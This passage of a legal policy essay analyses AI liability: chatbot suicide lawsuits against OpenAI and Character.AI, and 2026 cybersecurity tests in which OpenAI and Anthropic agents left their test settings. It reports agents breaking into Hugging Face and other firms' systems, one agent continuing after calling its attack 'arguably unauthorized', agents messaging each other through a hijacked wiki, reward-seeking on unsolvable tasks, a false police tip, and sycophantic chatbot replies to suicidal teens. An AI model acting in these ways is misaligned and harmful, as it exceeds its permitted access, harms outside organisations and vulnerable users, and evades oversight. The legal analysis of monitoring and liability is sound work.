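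The Raines call this "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They point to features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, such as its memory for personal details, human manner and tendency to agree with the user. They also point to two changes in ChatGPT's instructions. According to the complaint, the chatbot originally refused to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI told it to let users feel heard and never to quit the conversation, while not encouraging self-harm. In February 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the chatbot to take extra care instead. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, according to the complaint.

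The lawyers' case rests partly on the allegation, reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), that the company used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do so for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, OpenAI already had the means to take the precaution, and its burden in Hand's formula was small. OpenAI could reply that a copyrighted song is easier to recognise than a dangerous conversation, and that blocking the wrong conversation might cut off somebody who needs to talk.

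In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot, in a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and noted that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and, in Carrier Management (2025), objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its rules "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

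The terms of use are weak evidence that OpenAI could not have foreseen the misuse, because a company that forbids a use has plainly thought of it. The 100 referrals help OpenAI more, since they suggest that its safeguards often worked. But they also suggest that the system detected the danger many times, and a jury may ask why the conversations then continued.

In February 2026, the court combined twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, into a single proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order did not decide the merits of the cases. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. OpenAI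 argues that it is a service. *Raine* apparently has no trial date yet.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, also announced suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble claims that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

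### Deciding what a company should have foreseen

In these cases, the companies intended people to enjoy talking to their chatbots and to keep coming back. The families say the companies foresaw the danger this created, or at least should have. OpenAI says Adam's use was unforeseeable. A court has to choose between these accounts without relying too heavily on hindsight, which makes almost any disaster look predictable.

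A court considers foreseeability twice in a negligence case. When deciding whether the company owed a duty, it considers the risk in general terms. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", and who can control that risk, has a duty to lessen it. She held that Garcia had alleged enough, because Character Technologies had released the app and, according to the complaint, knew of its inherent risks. Later, when deciding whether the breach caused the death, the court considers what happened to this particular person.

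Internal warnings are often the best evidence of what a company knew. Garcia alleged that in 2021 Google refused to release the founders' earlier model, LaMDA, to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. Conway found it plausible to infer from this and other alleged research into the dangers that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

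That is a large inference. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider evidence of any corrective measures Google took after 2021. The warning was also very general. It was that people would treat a chatbot as if it meant what it wrote, and someone could foresee that without foreseeing that a child might become dependent on one and die. As with defects under Europe's product liability law, much depends on how broadly a court describes the danger.

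Each new complaint can make the same conduct harder for a company to excuse. Adam Raine died six months after Garcia had sued over a different app. OpenAI could say that it learned little from her case because Character.AI sold role-play with fictional companions, while ChatGPT was a general assistant. It would struggle to say this about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, because the Raines' suit had by then been public for almost eight months. His father alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. A later plaintiff still has to show that the earlier incidents were similar and that the company failed to respond reasonably.

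OpenAI had responded to the Raines' suit by announcing parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use later improvements like these to prove earlier negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. The improvements may still help show that a safer design was possible.

A developer's responsibility also depends on what it knows about its model's tendencies. If tests show that a model agrees with whatever users tell it, a reasonable developer should ask what it will say to a user who thinks life is meaningless. The developer does not need to foresee the particular conversation. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot each week, that one in a thousand of them talks about suicide, and that the safeguards fail in one in a hundred of those conversations. The developer can then expect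 1,000 failures a week, which is reason enough to improve the safeguards even without knowing who will be affected.

OpenAI's alleged change to its chatbot's instructions may be the most telling evidence in *Raine*. If OpenAI once told the chatbot to refuse to discuss self-harm, it had foreseen that people would raise the subject. The company could still defend the change as a considered decision, because a flat refusal may leave a desperate person feeling more alone. The jury could weigh that argument in deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but it would not show that the danger was unforeseeable.

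### When a person's own act intervenes

To prove causation, plaintiffs normally have to show that the death would not have happened without the company's carelessness or the product's defect, and that it was not too remote a consequence. Both are hard to prove when somebody dies by suicide.

If 100 million people use a chatbot, and similar people die by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, 10,000 users will die by suicide each year even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. So a person's use of ChatGPT before death is not evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it. The families need to show what ChatGPT said and how the person responded.

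These plaintiffs have better records than most, because few people harmed by bad advice have a transcript of it. But a transcript records only one influence on a person's life, and suicide seldom has a single cause. The jury would also have to consider what would have happened if ChatGPT had refused to discuss suicide. Adam might have turned to his family, or he might have looked elsewhere for the same information.

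The second difficulty is that the person who died made a choice. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide. Florida recognises an exception for those who take custody of someone, such as a hospital that admits a patient. The hospital can't excuse its carelessness by blaming the patient's act, because it was supervising him partly to prevent that act.

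Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. She relied on the company's control over an app that she said targeted children, but Conway found no authority for extending the exception that far. The claim survived because of the more general duty not to create foreseeable risks. Unlike a hospital, a chatbot developer can't restrain a user, but it may see signs of danger that nobody else sees, and it controls what its chatbot writes next.

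The danger may also have been harder to detect during the conversation than the transcript suggests in hindsight. "Come home" is an ordinary phrase in a romantic role-play, and a human stranger might have missed its meaning. The case against Character Technologies is therefore stronger if it is based on months of conversations with a child rather than on the last reply.

Garcia's failure-to-warn claim avoided part of the problem because it concerned her own choices as well as her son's. She alleged that if she had known of the dangers, she would have kept him off the app and looked for other help. A defendant can defeat such a claim by showing that the parent already knew of the risk or had ignored the warnings. The defendants wanted her to plead that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's devices, but Conway knew of no authority requiring this.

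Causation is even harder to establish when the user harms somebody else. OpenAI faces a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI's position is strong if the gunman concealed his purpose behind innocent questions. But if he revealed it, his crime was exactly the danger a safeguard should have addressed, and it is difficult to see why his guilt should excuse the company entirely.

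Another suit alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a mentally unwell man who then became violent. In 2026, a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed alongside a similar state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The judge rejected only OpenAI's argument that the two cases overlapped too much, and did not decide whether the chatbot had caused any harm.

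### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

Garcia (2025) described her son's death in written testimony for a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in September 2025. Later that month, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide, so companies could no longer avoid product liability by calling their chatbots services.

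The bill would cover developers of AI systems of any size or capability. It would sometimes cover deployers, mainly when they substantially modify a system or deliberately misuse it. Victims could sue on four grounds: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and the sale of a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue.

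The bill would settle the dispute over products and services but not the one over causation, so a family would still have to prove that the defect had led to the death. It also would not make developers pay for every unforeseeable harm, since its tests concern defects and reasonably foreseeable uses. It would mostly bring the rest of the country closer to the position Conway took provisionally in Florida.

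California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. Like the AI LEAD Act, it has no capability threshold, so it applies to OpenAI, a start-up with a companion app and the furniture workshop that uses a purchasing agent.

AB 316 rules out one crude version of the responsibility gap, in which a company blames its machine and says that nobody was in control. It expressly keeps other defences, including evidence about causation, lack of foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI has used these defences against the Raines, so the law would do little to help a family in their position. It also would not help the neighbour when the powder and the oil ignite, because the purchasing agent's developer could still argue that the fire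 was unforeseeable.

### What a compute threshold would miss

The alleged danger in these cases came from companionship, persuasion and the age of the users, none of which training compute measures. A company doesn't need a larger model to make a chatbot appear to type or to leave out an age check, and it can rewrite the chatbot's instructions with little or no further training. A start-up could build a companion for lonely teenagers on a downloaded open-weight model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

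Other thresholds would not cover these cases either. Character.AI's premium version cost $9.99 a month, so the company would have needed about 4.2 million paying subscribers to reach the state laws' revenue threshold of $500 million a year. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm that could arise from a single incident, so deaths that occur one at a time would not meet its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, however many there were.

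Capability matters, because a better model may remember more, imitate affection more convincingly and be more persuasive. But even a fairly weak model may be persuasive enough to endanger a child who has come to depend on it. A very capable model that checks contracts for a law firm poses little danger of this kind.

Supporters of frontier laws can reply that those laws address a different kind of harm. Tests of whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon do not measure whether it is safe for a lonely 14-year-old. The frontier laws in force do not bar the claims that Garcia and the Raines brought. Even Illinois's rejected SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from some suits over mass casualties, would not have applied to a suit over a single death.

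This is a good defence of an added duty, but it relies on ordinary law to cover what that duty does not. If the California court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families will lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence. If it decides that the output is protected speech, they may lose more. Lawsuits also begin after somebody has died, whereas the frontier laws are meant to make companies look for dangers beforehand.

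A preventive rule for companion chatbots would need its own trigger, such as whether the product keeps up an emotional relationship with its users or is likely to attract children. A company could check both before release without knowing how much compute went into the model. The rule could then require an age check, tests with long conversations about self-harm, and a way to bring in human help. These precautions would cost money, and age checks would take away some of users' privacy, but the precautions would cost much less than testing a model for every catastrophic ability.

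## The 2026 tests in which models entered other companies' systems

In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that during cybersecurity tests, models had gone beyond the settings meant to confine them and harmed other organisations by entering their real computer systems. The people whose families sued over chatbots after their deaths had chosen to use them, but these organisations had never agreed to deal with the models. The developers had asked for attacks on practice targets and wanted nothing else attacked, so they did not intend the harm, but they probably could have foreseen it.

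### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. The main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs these tests to learn how well a model can attack software and what safeguards it needs before release. A research model OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The two models were running as perhaps 1,000 separate agents in all, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

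Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data. The incident also affected a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service. The agents broke into OpenAI's own systems as well and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers lost no data.

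According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". They were looking for the answers to a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune concluded that the AI did not know it was hacking.

The records that OpenAI published a month later don't fully support this. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then continued, while some other agents refused to take part. A prosecutor would use such notes as evidence of intent if a person had written them, but a program wrote these, and nobody at OpenAI knew at the time what it was doing to Hugging Face.

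### Three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest from April. In each case, an outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment.

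Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and they treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

In the most serious incident, a model obtained passwords from a real company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, a harmful program that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems. One of them belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted, and the program stole that company's credentials. In the third, a model broke into one company's application. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything before Anthropic told them.

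The three Claude models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. An unreleased research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic finds this pattern mildly encouraging but admits that it comes from three accidents, not an experiment. The Opus runs are the hardest for the company to explain, because the false statement about internet access explains why the attack began but not why it continued.

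### What the companies blamed and what they changed

OpenAI attributed the incident to its models' misaligned behaviour, missing safeguards, and a slow response to early warnings. "Misaligned" means that the models pursued ends their developer did not want. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this, as Axios notes that some models were rewarded during training after getting results by unintended methods. OpenAI had also set problems that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among those 198.

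These causes resulted from the developer's own decisions. OpenAI chose what to reward, set the tasks and ran the tests on its own machines. It had not delivered the research model to anyone, so this differs from the case Matthias imagined, in which a manufacturer loses control of a machine after delivery.

Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around a model. Anthropic sells the models, so this description serves its interests. It is a fair account of how the models reached the internet, but it is less fair for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to repairs but leaves open how much Irregular is to blame.

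The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against overemphasising the distinction between a faulty model and a faulty set-up. In either case, an outside organisation wants to know whether the system can harm it when someone's assumption about a boundary is wrong.

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It locked away the research model, isolated its test machines more thoroughly and gave staff clearer rules on when to stop a run. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It has promised to monitor test records continuously and check suppliers more rigorously. It was also arranging an independent review by METR, an organisation that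 evaluates AI models.

### The warnings in May and June

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents accessing the internet without permission and an agent leaving messages for others. On 27 June, according to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. The company closed some of the security holes and restarted the cybersecurity tests. Within days, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not connect its tests with the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

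OpenAI replies that the people who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what others had seen in May, and that the signs look clear only in hindsight. This is a weak defence in negligence, because courts generally treat what employees learn at work as known to the company. A reasonable developer that tests its models' hacking ability would make sure a report of agents on the internet reached someone who could stop the tests.

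The company can also point out that the agents used software flaws that nobody had known about. As with Tay, however, responsibility depends on whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and OpenAI had good reason to expect it. The company had trained and instructed these agents to find software flaws, and it had already seen some of the agents reach the internet.

OpenAI already had a suitable precaution. It monitored the written reasoning of its models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It found afterwards that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That finding slightly overstates how well the precaution would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident. Still, extending an existing monitor to a few more tests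 would probably have taken little extra work or money.

Suppose the extension would have cost $200,000 and cut the chance of a $20 million intrusion from 5% to 1%. It would have reduced the expected loss by $800,000, which is more than it cost, so a developer that left it out would have been negligent under Hand's formula.

The formula's result is less certain for some other safeguards. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. But running the test that way would partly defeat its purpose, which is to learn what a model can do without those restraints. Monitoring avoids this problem because it restrains the model only once something goes wrong.

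Anthropic reported no early warnings of this kind. In its review, about one run in 23,500 had entered a real system. A manager planning a single test would ignore a risk that small, but a company planning 100,000 more tests under the same conditions should expect about four intrusions. Anthropic learned this rate only in July, so it could not have used the figure in April. However, a connection left open by mistake is a common hazard in computer security. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections carefully before the tests and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped.

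### A failed barrier and an open connection

OpenAI had tested its barrier before its models got past it, whereas Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open without realising. If we consider only the barrier, Anthropic looks more careless, because checking whether a machine is online takes little effort, far less than building a barrier that withstands an attack nobody has thought of.

The warnings support the opposite judgment. OpenAI continued after its own staff and alarm had detected the problem, while Anthropic found its incidents in a voluntary review and stopped testing the same day. A negligence claim against OpenAI therefore seems stronger, though it would rest more on the decisions to continue in June and July than on the barrier.

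A model that works its way out of a test is more frightening than one that gets out through access left open, and that is a good reason to worry about what such models will do next. It is not a good reason to blame OpenAI more, because a developer could be blameless for an alarming escape or badly at fault for a dull one, depending on how careful it was.

Irregular's role complicates the claims against Anthropic. American courts don't usually make a company pay for an independent contractor's carelessness, although they make exceptions for especially dangerous work. This rule would probably help Anthropic little, because the misunderstanding was partly its own, it wrote the instructions that misled the models, and it ran the models without the safeguards its customers get. The victims could sue both companies, and a court could divide the loss between them, as Hand divided the loss of the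 *Anna C*.

But a victim first has to know whom to sue. Lowenstein Sandler observes that in both cases the company that caused the harm held most of the evidence and looked at it only after an outside event. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and gone to the FBI, so the firm slightly overstates the problem when it adds that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves. But Hugging Face could not tell whose agents they were, and if OpenAI had not found and disclosed the connection, it might never have known whom to sue.

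### Later disclosures

More cases followed. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during testing, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model entering outside systems. OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into a non-public part of an Australian government health portal, taken over a German wiki to exchange messages, and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios.

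In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The problem is therefore wider than hacking, because a false report can waste officers' time or bring them to an innocent person's door.

After July, no developer could plausibly call such an incident unforeseeable. But Google's incidents happened in May and Anthropic's earliest in April, so both companies can still say they lacked the warning everyone has now.

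### Hacking law and the missing intention

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without permission. For some offences, they need not have intended to cause damage. In 1991, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose program had spread across the early internet and disrupted far more computers than he had planned. The court did so because he had intended the program to get into other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

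A prosecutor could try to show that the company went ahead while virtually certain that an intrusion would happen, which criminal law often treats as intention. The reported facts fall well short of this. The staff who let the test continue in June seem to have misjudged the danger, which is evidence of carelessness.

The agents came closer to having a hacker's purpose, but an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute it. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that courts cannot readily call an action illegal when the actor has no legal status. It reports a proposal to impose legal duties on AI agents without granting them any rights. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law. On its own, this would do little for Hugging Face, because the agent has no money and imprisonment would have no effect on it. It would help if the law also held the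 developer liable for the agent's offences, as it holds employers liable for many of their employees' wrongs even when they have supervised them carefully.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar point at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He said that legislators wrote the intent requirement with human offenders in mind, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This resembles Matthias's responsibility gap but has a different cause. People at OpenAI may well have been at fault, but the statute requires an intention that none of them had.

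Weil's warning applies most strongly to criminal law. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, though stolen data and the cost of investigating a breach are hard to classify as bodily injury or property damage. American product liability would probably not help, because OpenAI was only using the models internally, and neither would the European directive, because Hugging Face is a company. A careless test could therefore cause a company a large loss that it can't easily recover.

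### The White House and existing liability law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, agrees with Bessent that existing liability laws would work better than new regulation, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

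After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's new AI task force told companies to report incidents at once and repair any harm. It said that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" but specified no consequences. Ohm testified that no existing law required AI companies to report that someone had hacked or exploited their most advanced models, according to a summary in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). State transparency laws do require reports of some safety incidents, so he must have meant that there was no general duty to report.

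There is a good case for relying on liability. Like SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, it lets developers choose their own precautions. Ohm praised the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He thinks state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could both apply to AI agents.

But Bessent's argument works only if the creators are liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share the responsibility. If existing law would leave Hugging Face to bear its own loss, OpenAI has less reason to prevent another. For liability to replace regulation, as Bessent and Sacks want, Congress or the courts must first establish that developers are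 liable for such losses. The administration's position therefore supports passing new liability laws more than it supports keeping the existing ones unchanged.

Dividing the cost is another problem. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customises an agent and the user who gives it a task, any of whom may share responsibility. The Hugging Face case is simpler than most because OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set their tasks, so it cannot blame a customer.

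### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October, according to Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that operators and developers of AI agents could face criminal and civil liability for hacking.

According to 葉, the bill would make an operator, roughly what other laws on this subject call a deployer, liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. The federal and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the Act's offences.

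A company that tests its agent's hacking ability knows that the agent may be able to hack. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the question would therefore be whether their safeguards were reasonable, much as in an ordinary negligence case. Under the words "should have known", a developer also cannot protect itself by never running the test.

Hawley described the standard more leniently at the September hearing, where he spoke of companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way". Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, which is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable care. The decision to let the test continue in June might count as careless without being reckless. If Congress takes up the bill, the standard it adopts could determine whether developers are liable for such decisions.

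Criminal penalties for carelessness are also severe. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison if their products cause damage. This would get their attention, but it might make them less willing to publish what went wrong. Anthropic found its incidents in a voluntary review, and the organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. A company that risked prosecution might hesitate to start such a review. The bill would work better with a duty to report, so that a company could not gain by staying silent.

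葉's summary mentions no threshold of compute, revenue or damage. The test of whether the developer should have known that its agent could hack works as a narrow capability threshold. A simple agent that can only reorder stock would not meet it. But many small companies build agents on general-purpose models that can attack software, and those companies might be covered too. It would then be harder to decide whether the developer was the small company, the maker of the model or both.

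The bill is still a proposal, and reports differ on whether the senators have introduced it. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, while LaCasse wrote that they had announced plans to do so.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, who also co-wrote the draft federal framework for frontier developers, released a broader proposal on 7 October, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (press release, via Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. That is a form of strict liability, and it does not appear to be limited to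 catastrophes, unlike the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI should have acted on the warnings, and Anthropic's victims would not have to show who had misunderstood whom, but they would all still have to prove that the agent caused their loss. The CLAIM Act would also seem to cover harm unrelated to hacking, such as the consequences of a false report to the police.

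In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability in these cases if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm third parties. The July incidents are not the best evidence that it is inadequate, because better monitoring or a simple check might well have prevented them. His question will matter more once developers take those precautions and some agents still escape.

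Strict liability would give a developer good reason to test its agents, and a stronger reason to contain the tests properly. A developer might object that the rule would punish it for testing. These tests exist to protect the public, and a company that had to pay for every accident in them might run fewer. But if it released a dangerous agent without testing it, it would be liable for what the agent did to customers and strangers, which could cost far more.

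Ohm instead suggested amending the hacking statute so that victims could sue developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack. He would reserve strict liability for serious injury or death connected with such an attack. Hugging Face would benefit only from the first change, because nobody was hurt.

The table applies present hacking law and the two proposals, as their sponsors and the press describe them, to four cases.

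| | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act today | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Probably no offence, as nobody at OpenAI intended it | Liability if OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable | Liability even if OpenAI was careful |
| Claude models enter real companies through an open connection | Probably no offence, as nobody at Anthropic intended it | Liability if Anthropic's safeguards were unreasonable | Liability even if Anthropic was careful |
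| A model sends the police a false tip that harms someone | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably liability |
| The purchasing agent stores the powder beside the oil | Does not apply | Does not apply | Possibly liability |

The last row depends on how the CLAIM Act would define harm caused by an agent. If storing two products together counts, the neighbour could recover her $2 million from the developer. She could not if the agent itself must have misbehaved, because it did only what a careful buyer might have done.

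The CLAIM Act is still a discussion draft and has no formal standing until a member introduces it as a bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day the draft was released.

### Capability before release

Capability mattered more in these incidents than in the chatbot lawsuits, because a weak agent could not have done what OpenAI's research model did, even with poor supervision. OpenAI has since adopted its own capability threshold. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. A developer can apply this kind of rule to a new model without waiting for a legislature to revise a threshold measured in FLOP.

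The threshold should not be very high. Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques against the organisations whose systems they entered, so less capable models might have done some of the same damage. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' abilities soon. A student with such a model may be able to cause a similar incident, and a law limited to companies with $500 million in revenue would not cover the student.

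A threshold based on the size of the harm would have missed all of these cases. Nobody died, and no reported loss came near the $1 billion that several American laws and bills use to define a catastrophe. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". A rule meant to prevent catastrophes has to cover such incidents, at least by requiring developers to report them, because they show which precautions are failing while the damage is still small.

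When a duty begins matters as much as its capability threshold. Many rules for advanced AI apply when a developer releases a model or puts it on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a duty that began at release would never have applied to it. If a model can attack software, its developer's duties to contain and monitor it need to begin as soon as it can act on a computer, including during training.

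## A proposal for liability without fault above a threshold

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the Asilomar conference, published a model bill for American states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make the developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophes their models cause, even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Developers that had never passed a compute threshold would owe nothing under it.

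### What the ARCH Act would do

The bill classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, as American courts do with blasting with dynamite. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for all catastrophic harm its model causes. Victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that it was defective or that anyone had been careless. Because the bill covers development as well as release, it would apply to a model that escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, if the escape caused a catastrophe.

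The bill counts four kinds of harm as catastrophic: the deaths of at least 100 people, substantial injury or illness to at least 500, more than $1 billion in property damage, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It doesn't specify how large a disruption must be to count as significant, so a court would have to decide whether, for example, a two-hour power cut in one town qualifies.

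A developer reaches the threshold if its models together cause 100 deaths in any twelve months, even in separate events. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill could cover suicides linked to chatbots, and 100 such deaths in a year would make the developer strictly liable for all of them. The rule would be awkward to administer because the first family to sue could not know whether its claim qualified until courts had linked 99 other deaths to the same company.

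Only frontier developers would be liable under the bill. It exempts deployers, resellers, cloud providers, users and universities, as long as they are independent of the developers involved. Even a user who deliberately caused the catastrophe would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to him. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could claim the full sum from any of them and leave them to divide it. The bill also voids contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability.

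The common-law rule that the bill borrows has no minimum harm, so a blasting crew must pay even for a single broken window. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill describes frontier development as ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". However, the clause that declares it so contains no such condition, and another clause preserves ordinary common-law claims. If a model caused one house to burn down, the owner could therefore argue that the legislature had declared frontier development abnormally dangerous for every purpose, and that the developer was strictly liable for that loss too. A state that wanted to prevent this argument would need to write the harm threshold into the clause that makes the declaration.

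### Which threshold does the excluding

The bill applies to a company only if it has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A model is "frontier" if it can work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and can cause catastrophic harm.

This capability test excludes almost nothing, because nobody can sue under the bill until a catastrophe has happened, and a model that has caused one was evidently capable of it. The requirement of two areas excludes single-purpose tools, such as Knight Capital's trading program, but every modern chatbot meets it. For general-purpose models, then, who is liable depends on the compute threshold.

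Compute is only a loose guide to danger, as DeepSeek-V3 showed. Suppose two models cause identical blackouts, but one developer's largest training run took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the other's took 9 × 10^25, so only the first is above the threshold. The first developer pays however careful it was, while people who lost just as much in the second blackout have to prove carelessness or a defect. A compute threshold is useful before anyone knows what a model can do, but a court awarding damages already knows what harm the model can cause.

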